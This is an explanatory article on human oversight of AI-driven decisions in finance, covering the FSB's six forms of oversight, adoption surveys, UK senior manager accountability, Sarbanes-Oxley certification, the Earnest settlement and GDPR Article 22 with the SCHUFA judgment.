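# Human Oversight of AI-Driven Decisions in Finance

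## How is the work of overseeing financial decisions changing?

Human oversight of AI-driven decisions in finance refers to how people in banks, insurers, trading firms and company finance departments understand, check, correct or stop the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use. A decision is AI-driven if an AI system makes it, or if a person makes it largely on the basis of an AI system's output. For example, a loan officer who follows whatever a model recommends is making an AI-driven decision.

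Financial firms have long used AI, mostly machine learning, in which a model learns from past cases to predict or classify new ones. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, has spread through the sector since late 2022. AI agents, which are newer still, plan and carry out tasks of several steps using tools such as databases or payment systems.

### Five decisions

A lender's model can use a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely they are to default, and the lender's cut-off turns that estimate into an approval or a refusal. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), describes several banks that decide credit card and car loan requests this way. In small-business lending, the system more often prepares the decision for a person to make. One regional bank in the FSB's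 case studies uses generative AI to extract figures from company documents and draft the credit proposal, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The FSB puts the tool's accuracy in extracting financial data at over 80%, so the human approver still has to find its errors.

A person has no time to approve each decision to block a card payment, because the bank's model scores the payment while the customer waits at the till. The bank declines the payment if the score is above a certain level. The FSB describes one large international bank where AI systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An AI agent there looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for catching them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB credits it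 with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in half a year, though a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from other causes.

In money-laundering monitoring, a model raises an alert when an account's transactions look unusual, and an investigator decides whether to close the case or take it further. Some firms now also use generative AI to gather the evidence and draft the investigator's report. The investigator makes the final decision on each alert but never sees the accounts that the model did not flag, and a missed case can do as much harm as a wrongly closed one.

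A fund manager may decide to buy a security and leave a trading algorithm to choose the timing and size of each order it sends to the market. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) found little evidence of firms using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Some firms are exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare the instructions for executing trades.

The last example is a supplier invoice in the finance department of an ordinary company. Software reads the invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery record, assigns it to an account and proposes payment. If everything matches, the company may pay without anyone opening the invoice. Otherwise, a clerk looks into it. Most of these decisions are trivial, but a fraudster who gets a false bank account number into the supplier file can turn a routine payment into a large loss.

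### Controls built for people

Firms had controls on financial decisions long before AI. Under the maker-checker rule, one person enters a transaction and another approves it before it takes effect. For example, a clerk enters a payment to a supplier and a supervisor releases it. Segregation of duties applies the same principle to a whole process. The employee who adds suppliers to the firm's records should not also approve their invoices or reconcile the bank statement, because someone who controls every stage can both commit a fraud and hide it.

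Banks and insurers commonly organise firm-wide control in three lines of defence. The first line is the business units, which take the risks and run the daily checks. The second line, risk management and compliance, sets the rules and challenges the business. The third line, internal audit, independently examines whether the other two are doing their work, and reports to the board.

Having a person approve a model's proposals resembles maker-checker, with the model as the maker, but differs in two ways. A human maker's slow pace limits how much reaches the checker, and a model has no such limit. The checker can also ask a human colleague why an entry looks odd, while many models offer no comparable explanation.

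An AI agent that can both edit the supplier file and release payments undermines segregation of duties, so the company has to divide those permissions. The FSB applies a related principle to staff, saying that people who took no part in designing a system should monitor it after deployment. The three lines model is easier to apply to AI because, even when people made every decision, risk managers and auditors seldom read them all and relied on tests, samples and records.

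### Why volume changes the work

The pressure on case-by-case approval is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a firm's systems make 100,000 decisions a day and that a reviewer needs three minutes for each:

100,000 decisions × 3 minutes = 300,000 minutes = 5,000 hours of review a day.

That would take 625 people working eight hours a day without a break. Halving the time per case would still require more than 300 full-time reviewers, and doubling the number of decisions would double the number of reviewers. This estimate assumes three minutes per case and doesn't establish whether a person can review a case properly in that time.

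When the number of signals is very large, even heavy filtering can leave too many for people to review. If the bank with 80 million daily signals sent only one in a thousand to a person, spending three minutes on each would take 4,000 hours a day. By contrast, an international insurer in the FSB's case studies receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Its AI system drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, a task that used to take staff one to three days, and the underwriting team reviews the drafts. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job, so it remains practical for people to review every case.

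Work can be produced too quickly for people to review it effectively, even when every item matters. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance makes this point in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) about software engineering in financial firms, where manual review is becoming less effective because of the volume and pace of AI-generated code.

People who oversee financial decisions now approve fewer individual decisions. They spend more time checking the data that enters the system, setting limits on what it may do, keeping records from which someone else can reconstruct a decision, and testing whether the results are right. The fraud analysts at the large bank already work this way. They approve detection rules, which then apply to payments that no analyst will see.

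This means that people give fewer approvals, but a mistake in one can do more damage. A supervisor who wrongly releases one payment loses the value of that payment, while an analyst who wrongly approves a rule repeats the error in every payment to which the rule applies, until somebody notices. People still approve some decisions individually, as the insurer's underwriters do, and in some cases the law requires it.

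### The FSB's six forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies, has published the fullest recent list of available oversight arrangements. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding. It published the list as a consultation report on 10 June 2026, invited comments until 22 July, and issued the final version on 15 October. The main changes strengthened the advice on AI agents, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

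The consultation report offers 12 practices that financial institutions of all types can choose from, with lighter application for small firms and low-risk uses. It expressly does not set an international standard or change firms' duties under local law. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), still expects the practices to influence how supervisors work, because they bring together expectations already emerging among the major financial regulators.

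Under the tenth practice, a firm should match its human oversight to the materiality and risk of each use, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, meaning the degree to which people can be told why it produced a given output. The Greek trade outlet InfoCom, in *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), reports the same criteria in the final version. The FSB calls oversight meaningful only if the people concerned have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

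The June report lists six common forms of oversight. Four of the examples below come from the FSB. The other two, for AI-in-the-loop and human-in-command, apply the FSB's definitions to card payments and supplier invoices.

| Form of oversight | What it involves | Financial example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision before it takes effect | A claims handler approves each health insurance claim that the system has assessed |
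| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people to monitor a system, and people respond to its alerts | A monitoring tool warns the fraud team that a card model is suddenly blocking far more payments than usual |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system decides, and a person monitors it and steps in when needed | A chatbot handles routine customer questions and alerts an employee when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human-in-command | People set the system's purpose, limits and degree of autonomy and review its overall effect | A finance director lets an agent pay known suppliers up to a fixed sum and reviews the results each month |
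| Kill switch | People can halt the system or restrict what it does | A trading firm disables an algorithm that is sending orders to the market |
| Contestability | People affected by a decision can appeal against it and obtain redress | A customer appeals against the refusal of a loan because she suspects bias |

Firms usually have reason to combine these forms because each has gaps. Human-in-the-loop is the closest to maker-checker, and the FSB considers it suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, but it is also the first form that the arithmetic above rules out.

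Human-on-the-loop oversight saves labour by sending only some cases to a person, often those in which the system reports low confidence. Its effectiveness depends on how cases are selected. If selection is based on low confidence, a wrong answer with a high confidence score is not sent for review. Human-in-command oversight involves people earlier, when they decide what the system may do at all. The FSB intends it for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

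A kill switch is useful only if the firm knows what happens next. Without a fallback, a bank that turns off its card fraud model must either block payments or let them through unchecked. For this reason, the FSB also counts gradual handovers of work from the system to people as kill switches. Contestability applies after the decision and relies on customers noticing an error and complaining, which few will do when the error is a loan they should not have received.

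AI-in-the-loop is perhaps the least familiar of the six, and the FSB expects firms to need it as they run more AI systems. Supervisors are starting to explore it too. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body of securities regulators, reported in a toolkit for supervisors finalised in May 2026 that some of its members were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. One concern is that somebody must also check the monitoring system. In the FSB's view, firms and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

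### How far adoption has gone

The broadest recent evidence comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 352 financial firms, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. It covered 203 fintechs (technology-based financial firms) and 149 traditional institutions. The British foreign ministry supported the study, whose partners included the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements. Of the firms surveyed, 81% were at least piloting AI, and 40% had reached one of the two most advanced stages of adoption. Some 57% were piloting or using it to detect fraud, and 54% to model credit risk.

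The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that 52% of firms were piloting AI agents (29%) or had gone further (23%). The combined share was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions. More than half of the firms (55%) named the loss of human oversight among the main risks of AI.

These figures probably overstate adoption across the sector. Participation was voluntary, firms assessed their own progress, and the researchers warn that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to answer. More than a third of the sample had 50 employees or fewer, so the results also provide little information about the largest banks.

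Official British figures are older but show AI use rising. A joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024). Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The two authorities have since opened a 2026 survey that also covers AI agents. Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, expected its results by the end of the year.

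A survey by Nvidia, which sells the chips that much AI runs on, found that 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agents and that 21% had put them into production. The Cambridge researchers cite these figures beside their own. The two surveys differ in sample and wording, but in both, more than a fifth of responding firms appeared to have moved beyond trials.

The research firm FT Longitude, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries and found that 41% of their banks used AI agents. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% of the banks expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, while 42% had no defined kill switch for models that cross preset boundaries. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI to banks, and SAS also sells risk and compliance software, so they stand to gain from a finding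 that banks are adopting AI quickly and controlling it poorly. The answers about 2031 are expectations, so they are weaker evidence than the answers about current controls.

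## Who is answerable when an automated financial decision goes wrong?

Financial firms remain answerable for the decisions they automate. Accountability is the duty of a named person or firm to answer for a decision and bear the consequences. Financial law places duties on firms and the people who run them because an AI system holds no licence, has no money to compensate customers and cannot appear before a court.

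Accountability differs from transparency, though people easily confuse them. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad et al., 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for systems built on language models, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can judge the actor. A lender may publish a description of its model and tell an applicant why it refused her, but it is accountable only if somebody, such as a court or a regulator, can demand an explanation and impose a consequence.

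In Britain, this forum is often the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers. The FCA applies its existing rules to AI and has written no separate rulebook. Its October 2026 paper on good and poor practice covers tools that a firm builds itself, buys from a supplier, receives inside another product or gives to staff to support their decisions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, concludes in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. A lender therefore has the same responsibility whether its model refuses a loan on its own or a loan officer follows the model's advice.

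The firm compensates the customer and pays any fine. Individuals at the firm can be held accountable only if the law provides a way to link a particular failure to a particular person.

### The UK senior managers regime

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators struggled to discipline bank executives because decisions had passed through committees and no single person was clearly responsible. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other authorised firms since 2019. The senior managers part matters more for AI than the certification part, which requires firms to check every year that other staff who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs.

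Under the senior managers regime, responsibility is assigned before anything goes wrong. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must submit a statement of responsibilities setting out the parts of the business that person is in charge of. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains that firms under the regime need designated senior managers for activities involving AI. No senior management function is dedicated to AI, and Addleshaw Goddard, also a law firm, points to the chief operations function, whose holder runs a firm's internal operations and technology.

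Responsibility for a credit model is split among several executives. The operations chief runs the technology, the head of lending uses the model's results, and the chief risk officer oversees the people who test it. Unless their statements show where each person's responsibility ends, the regulator faces the same difficulty as it did with committees.

Being named in a statement does not make a manager liable for every error. Under the duty of responsibility in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to prove that:

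- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Even with a good credit model, a lender will refuse some people who would have repaid, and such a refusal doesn't necessarily break any rule. A case against a manager could start if, for example, the lender kept using a model it knew was getting people's incomes wrong and the manager did little about it.

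Under FCA guidance, the "reasonable steps" test depends on circumstances including what the manager knew or ought to have known, the size and complexity of the business, and whether the manager delegated work to a competent person and then supervised it. The FCA judges conduct by the standards of the time, without hindsight. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA's October paper describes it as good practice for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and to seek expertise where they need it.

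A head of lending doesn't need to be able to calculate a model's scores by hand, but she should have asked where the model performs badly and understood the answer. Many managers may fall short of this. According to a figure in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), from a hearing with FCA and Bank of England officials, only 34% of management feel they fully understand their models.

The British bank TSB's move to a new IT platform in 2018 did not involve AI, but it offers a useful precedent. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. A company in the same banking group had supplied the platform. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed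 this outsourcing properly, and in particular that it had obtained enough assurance about the supplier's readiness. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's test results without asking further questions runs a similar risk.

A senior manager therefore needs evidence from the time to defend herself. It should show that she knew what the system was for, that competent people independent of its builders tested it, what limits she set, which reports on errors and complaints reached her, and what she did when they showed problems. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA also expects the firm to be able to say who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using them.

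### Signing for the accounts

American law requires named executives to sign for a different kind of result, a company's published accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief of any company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whatever its industry, to each sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report.

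The two officers certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material untrue statement or misleading omission and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls over its reporting, and certify that they designed these controls or supervised their design, and that they have evaluated whether the company's disclosure controls work. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in the controls over financial reporting, and about any fraud involving management or employees with an important role in those controls. A separate provision, section 906, makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements, with up to 20 years in prison if the officer acts wilfully.

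The Act does not mention AI, but its emphasis on controls suits automated bookkeeping. Suppose that a company's software assigns a million invoices a year to accounts, at an average of $3,000 each:

1,000,000 invoices × $3,000 = $3 billion of spending.

If the software wrongly records 1% of that spending as long-term assets instead of current costs, the company overstates its profit for the year by about $30 million, before depreciation. No single error would attract attention. WorldCom's executives did something similar on purpose and on a much larger scale.

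Under section 302, a finance chief must be able to show that people tested how the software assigns invoices, that nobody could change its settings without approval, that staff reconciled the totals with other records, and that she heard about the errors they found. She does not have to read a million invoices herself, which would be impossible with or without AI. Many companies have the managers below her sign internal certificates for their own areas before she signs the public one. These give her evidence, but she remains responsible for the certificate she signs.

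The knowledge qualification gives some protection to an officer who honestly did not know about an error, but much less to one who certified the controls without having anyone evaluate them.

### Following one refused loan

A wrongly refused loan shows how responsibility divides inside a firm. In a hypothetical case, a nurse applies for a £9,000 car loan. She earns £2,900 a month, including £1,100 from extra shifts through a staffing agency. The lender uses a credit model bought from a software company, which updated it three weeks earlier. Since the update, the model has treated agency pay as irregular and excluded it. It therefore calculates the nurse's income as £1,800, and her score falls below the lender's cut-off. A lending officer confirms the refusal.

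A responsibility matrix assigns each part of an automated decision process to a named person, so that the firm knows whom to ask for each piece of evidence. Job titles vary between firms, and one person may fill several roles at a small firm.

| Role | Responsibility | What the person must be able to prove | The nurse's loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Accurate, complete and permitted input data | The pay records that reached the model matched their source | The records were correct |
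| Model owner | Daily operation of the model and changes to it | Which version scored the application, and who approved that version | Let the update install automatically |
| Validator | Independent tests before use and after important changes | What the tests covered, including people with several sources of income | Tested only the old version |
| Business head | The model's purpose, the cut-off and the results for customers | Reasons for the cut-off, and regular checks on refusals and complaints | Did not notice more refusals among agency workers |
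| Senior manager | The whole arrangement, within the statement of responsibilities | Reasonable steps to fill the roles, obtain reports and act on them | Had never required a new test after a supplier's update |
| Outside supplier | Whatever the contract promises about performance, information and notice of changes | Its own test results and the notice it sent | Described the update as minor |

The lender is answerable to the nurse in any event. She has no contract with the software company and has probably never heard of it. She also has a separate legal right to have a person review the decision.

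The person inside the lender who was closest to the cause may not be the one most at fault. The supplier introduced the error, but the model owner and the validator should have checked the new version before it affected customers. Whether the senior manager also failed depends partly on how often the supplier sent updates. She might reasonably have overlooked the need for a rule on updates if this was the first in five years, but that would be much harder to argue if they arrived every month.

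Wrongful refusals are also easy to miss. A lender sees the loss when it approves a bad loan and the borrower stops paying, but when it refuses a good applicant, it never learns that she would have repaid. Because default figures do not reveal these mistakes, the business head has to look for unusual patterns in refusals.

### Where responsibility falls through, especially with bought-in models

Gaps in accountability often appear because a firm starts using a system before deciding who is in charge of it. The National Law Review reports that the FCA found firms that had done this. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left their documentation incomplete.

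Bought-in models add gaps that the firm cannot close alone. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish providers, who supply the underlying language model, from integrators, who build a product on it, deployers, who use the product, and overseers. If a bank's credit assistant comes from a software company that relies on another company's language model, the provider and the integrator can each change the assistant's behaviour without any action by the bank. According to the review, the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later. The bank's validator may have no access to the training data or code and have to judge the model largely by its outputs.

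The remedy is mostly contractual. A lender can ask for advance notice of changes, time to test them, the right to stay on the old version in the meantime, access to the supplier's test results and help with investigating complaints. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* advises firms to review their contracts for third-party AI. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a global technology company. Its remaining options are to limit what the model decides, add its own checks or choose another model. A senior manager who takes none of these steps will find it hard to argue that she acted reasonably.

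British regulators have also gained direct powers over some suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. The first four, effective 13 July 2026, were units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported five more in November, bringing the total to nine.

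These powers would not have helped the nurse, because they concern operational resilience, meaning whether a supplier's services keep running. A model can run without interruption and still misjudge incomes. The Bank of England's announcement, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), states that financial firms remain responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency planning with their suppliers.

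### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending practices, including its use of AI models. Earnest had used such models since 2014, in a three-stage process with "knockout rules", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

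The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes the allegations against Earnest. One concerned its model's use of the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default, to assess individual applicants. Two people with the same income and credit history could therefore get different results because of where they had studied. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be disadvantaged in approvals and terms for one loan product. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, a disproportionate effect on a protected group, whether or not intended. According to the office, a knockout rule also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and the company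 sent applicants inaccurate notices about why it had turned them down.

The attorney general regarded human involvement as part of these problems. Her office alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions and that its staff had also made arbitrary loan assessments. The investigation covered both manual and automated underwriting. According to the National Law Review, the alleged lack of oversight extended to the company's override processes, in which people replace a system's decision with their own.

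Under the matrix, several roles share responsibility for the alleged failures. A validator should have run the disparate impact tests, the model owner should have questioned the college variable, and the business head should have had to justify the immigration rule. The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the variable and the rule, set up a detailed governance structure with written policies on AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that the parties used an assurance of discontinuance instead of a court order. No court therefore tested the allegations at trial. The company bore the penalty, and the attorney general's announcement does not describe any individual executive as liable.

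### Parliament's criticism and the replies

In Britain, the main dispute is whether general rules give people enough guidance. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. The committee concluded that the authorities were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI and accused them of a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. It also asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same date.

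The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April as *AI in financial services* (2026). All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises their replies. The Treasury replied that existing rules oblige firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI, and that it expected to make its first designations during the year. The FCA pointed to its contacts with firms and to its 2024 explanation of how the senior managers regime and its consumer protection rules apply to AI. The Bank of England cited its 2023 principles on model risk for banks, which it intends to build on.

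The authorities have since acted on several of the requests. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, the Treasury has made its designations, though the committee has said that the government may need to add specific AI firms as the technology spreads. The FCA's October paper contains 20 short case studies. When it came out, the FCA said that many firms still invest too little in governance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The same article reports that 86% of firms in a new joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England use AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey.

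The committee got less than it asked for on senior managers. The October paper creates no new regulatory expectations, and its list of good and poor examples gives less guidance than a statement of how much assurance is enough. The Mills Review, a study for the FCA of how AI will change retail finance, also left the senior managers regime unchanged. *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (Mondaq, 2026) expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. Until it does, executives have to infer their duties from general principles when a system acts with little human involvement.

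The regulators can reasonably argue that detailed rules would date quickly and that firms might follow them mechanically. But under general rules, individuals may learn what the reasonable steps were only when a regulator decides that they did not take them.

### Does each decision need its own human?

Some regulators doubt that keeping a human in the loop for every decision is the right safeguard. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to retain overall accountability, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

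The nurse's case supports them. The lending officer saw one application with a low income figure, which did not look strange. A monthly report showing that refusals of agency workers had doubled would have revealed the error, and a business head or senior manager can demand that kind of evidence. They can also change the process, while the officer can correct only the file in front of him. The Financial Stability Board's list of practices includes both clear responsibilities throughout the organisation and human oversight of individual uses, so a firm that names an accountable executive still has to decide where it needs reviewers.

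Overall accountability can become a formality, however. An executive may be responsible on paper for hundreds of systems that she cannot practically supervise. When something goes wrong, her firm may also prefer to blame someone more junior.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this second danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although years of automated flying had given them little practice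 for the emergency they suddenly faced.

The lending officer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose he confirms 200 refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives him two minutes and 15 seconds for each. His screen shows the nurse's score and the words "insufficient income", but not how the model calculated the income or that the supplier had changed it. He needs his supervisor's consent to reverse a refusal, and his managers question officers who do so often. But his name is on the decision, and a lender looking for a quick explanation could call the case human error.

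The UK regime offers some protection against this because it directs questions upwards, to whoever set the officer's workload and approved his screen. He is still not fully exempt, because the FCA's basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, cover most employees of financial firms. Senior managers can become crumple zones too, for example if a group head office imposes a model on its British subsidiary and leaves the local operations chief to answer for it. The reasonable steps test gives her a defence, provided she can show what she asked for and what head office refused.

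Fair blame depends on what each person could have done. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often invokes human oversight without stating who reviews a decision, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. Reviewers need the authority to reject the system's output and halt similar decisions without being punished for slowing things down. They need time to examine each case, which limits how many cases a manager can fairly give them. They also need to know the inputs, the reasons for the result, the system's known weaknesses and any recent changes.

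Where one of these is missing, responsibility should move to the person who could have supplied it. In the nurse's case, that means the manager who set the quota of 200 cases and the model owner who let the update through without telling anyone. It would be fair to blame the officer if he had handled 20 files that day, been given the full pay records, read a warning about the update and been free to approve the loan himself, but had still confirmed the refusal without looking.

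## When does the law require a person to decide or review?

A lending officer confirmed the refusal of the nurse's application after about two minutes. Her rights depend on whether the law treats the decision as his or the model's. If it counts as his, she can complain like any other customer. If it counts as the model's, she has further rights, and in the European Union (EU) the lender may have acted unlawfully by automating the decision.

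LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in Britain written with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. A person's involvement in a decision helps to determine whether it is "solely automated". Data protection law can also require the organisation to have a person review the decision.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organisations that use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if all three of these conditions are met:

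- there is a decision about the person;
- the decision is based solely on automated processing, including profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict such things as someone's finances or reliability;
- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that significantly affects a person. A single declined card payment probably doesn't affect the customer enough to count, but closing the account her wages are paid into probably does.

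Although the article speaks of a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle. A lender can break it even if no customer ever objects, so it has to establish in advance that one of three exceptions covers its system:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards;
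- the person has given explicit consent.

A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

Lenders mostly rely on the contract exception, but it can be hard to show that automation is "necessary". In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted the word strictly, saying that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But they accepted that a high volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, so an online lender with 50,000 applications a month has a better argument than a local savings bank with 50.

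### What counts as human involvement

The GDPR does not define "solely". The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word has long caused concern. On a literal reading, a lender could avoid the prohibition by paying someone to press a button.

The 2018 guidelines reject that reading. A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's results without actually influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. For the involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Guidelines do not bind courts, but national authorities apply them when they investigate.

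The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. A bank in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers actually do, not just a manual describing the review procedure.

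### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, shifted the focus from the employee to the credit score. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some she said were wrong.

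SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the point to the Court of Justice.

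On 7 December 2023, the judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. They went through the three conditions in turn:

1. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and it was automated.
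3. The score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, people could not obtain meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic because it had taken no decision, and the bank generally couldn't because it doesn't know how the score is calculated.

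Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of the factual finding that banks rarely lend to people with low scores. If banks often lent to them, the same calculation would be one piece of information among several. The judgment sets no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score.

A bank clerk who follows the score therefore confirms the refusal too late to prevent an automated decision, because the agency already made one when it calculated the score. The lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 then fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency needs its own exception. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so national law becomes important, and the Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden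 court to check whether Germany's law on scoring was adequate. The judgment therefore did not ban credit scores or decide that SCHUFA had acted illegally.

The law is less clear when a bank calculates the score itself. The argument about the gap concerned three separate parties, and a bank with its own model can explain its logic. But the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on who owns the model, and the guidelines on fabricated involvement apply to the bank in either case. A cautious bank would assume that Article 22 also covers its own scores if its clerks almost always follow them.

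### Plans to change Article 22

The EU has not yet amended Article 22, but a revision is under way. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. It would have reworded the article to state when solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. Both versions contain conditions, but the wording could matter because EU courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. In a doubtful case, the present wording would therefore give a lender less room to rely on solely automated decisions.

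The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, moved away from the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its apparent removal from an early compromise text. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. However, its preamble keeps one clarification that could matter more to lenders than the article's structure. A firm would not be barred from automating a decision under the contract exception just because a human could also take it. This would remove the most obvious objection to an automated loan decision, that a loan officer could have made it.

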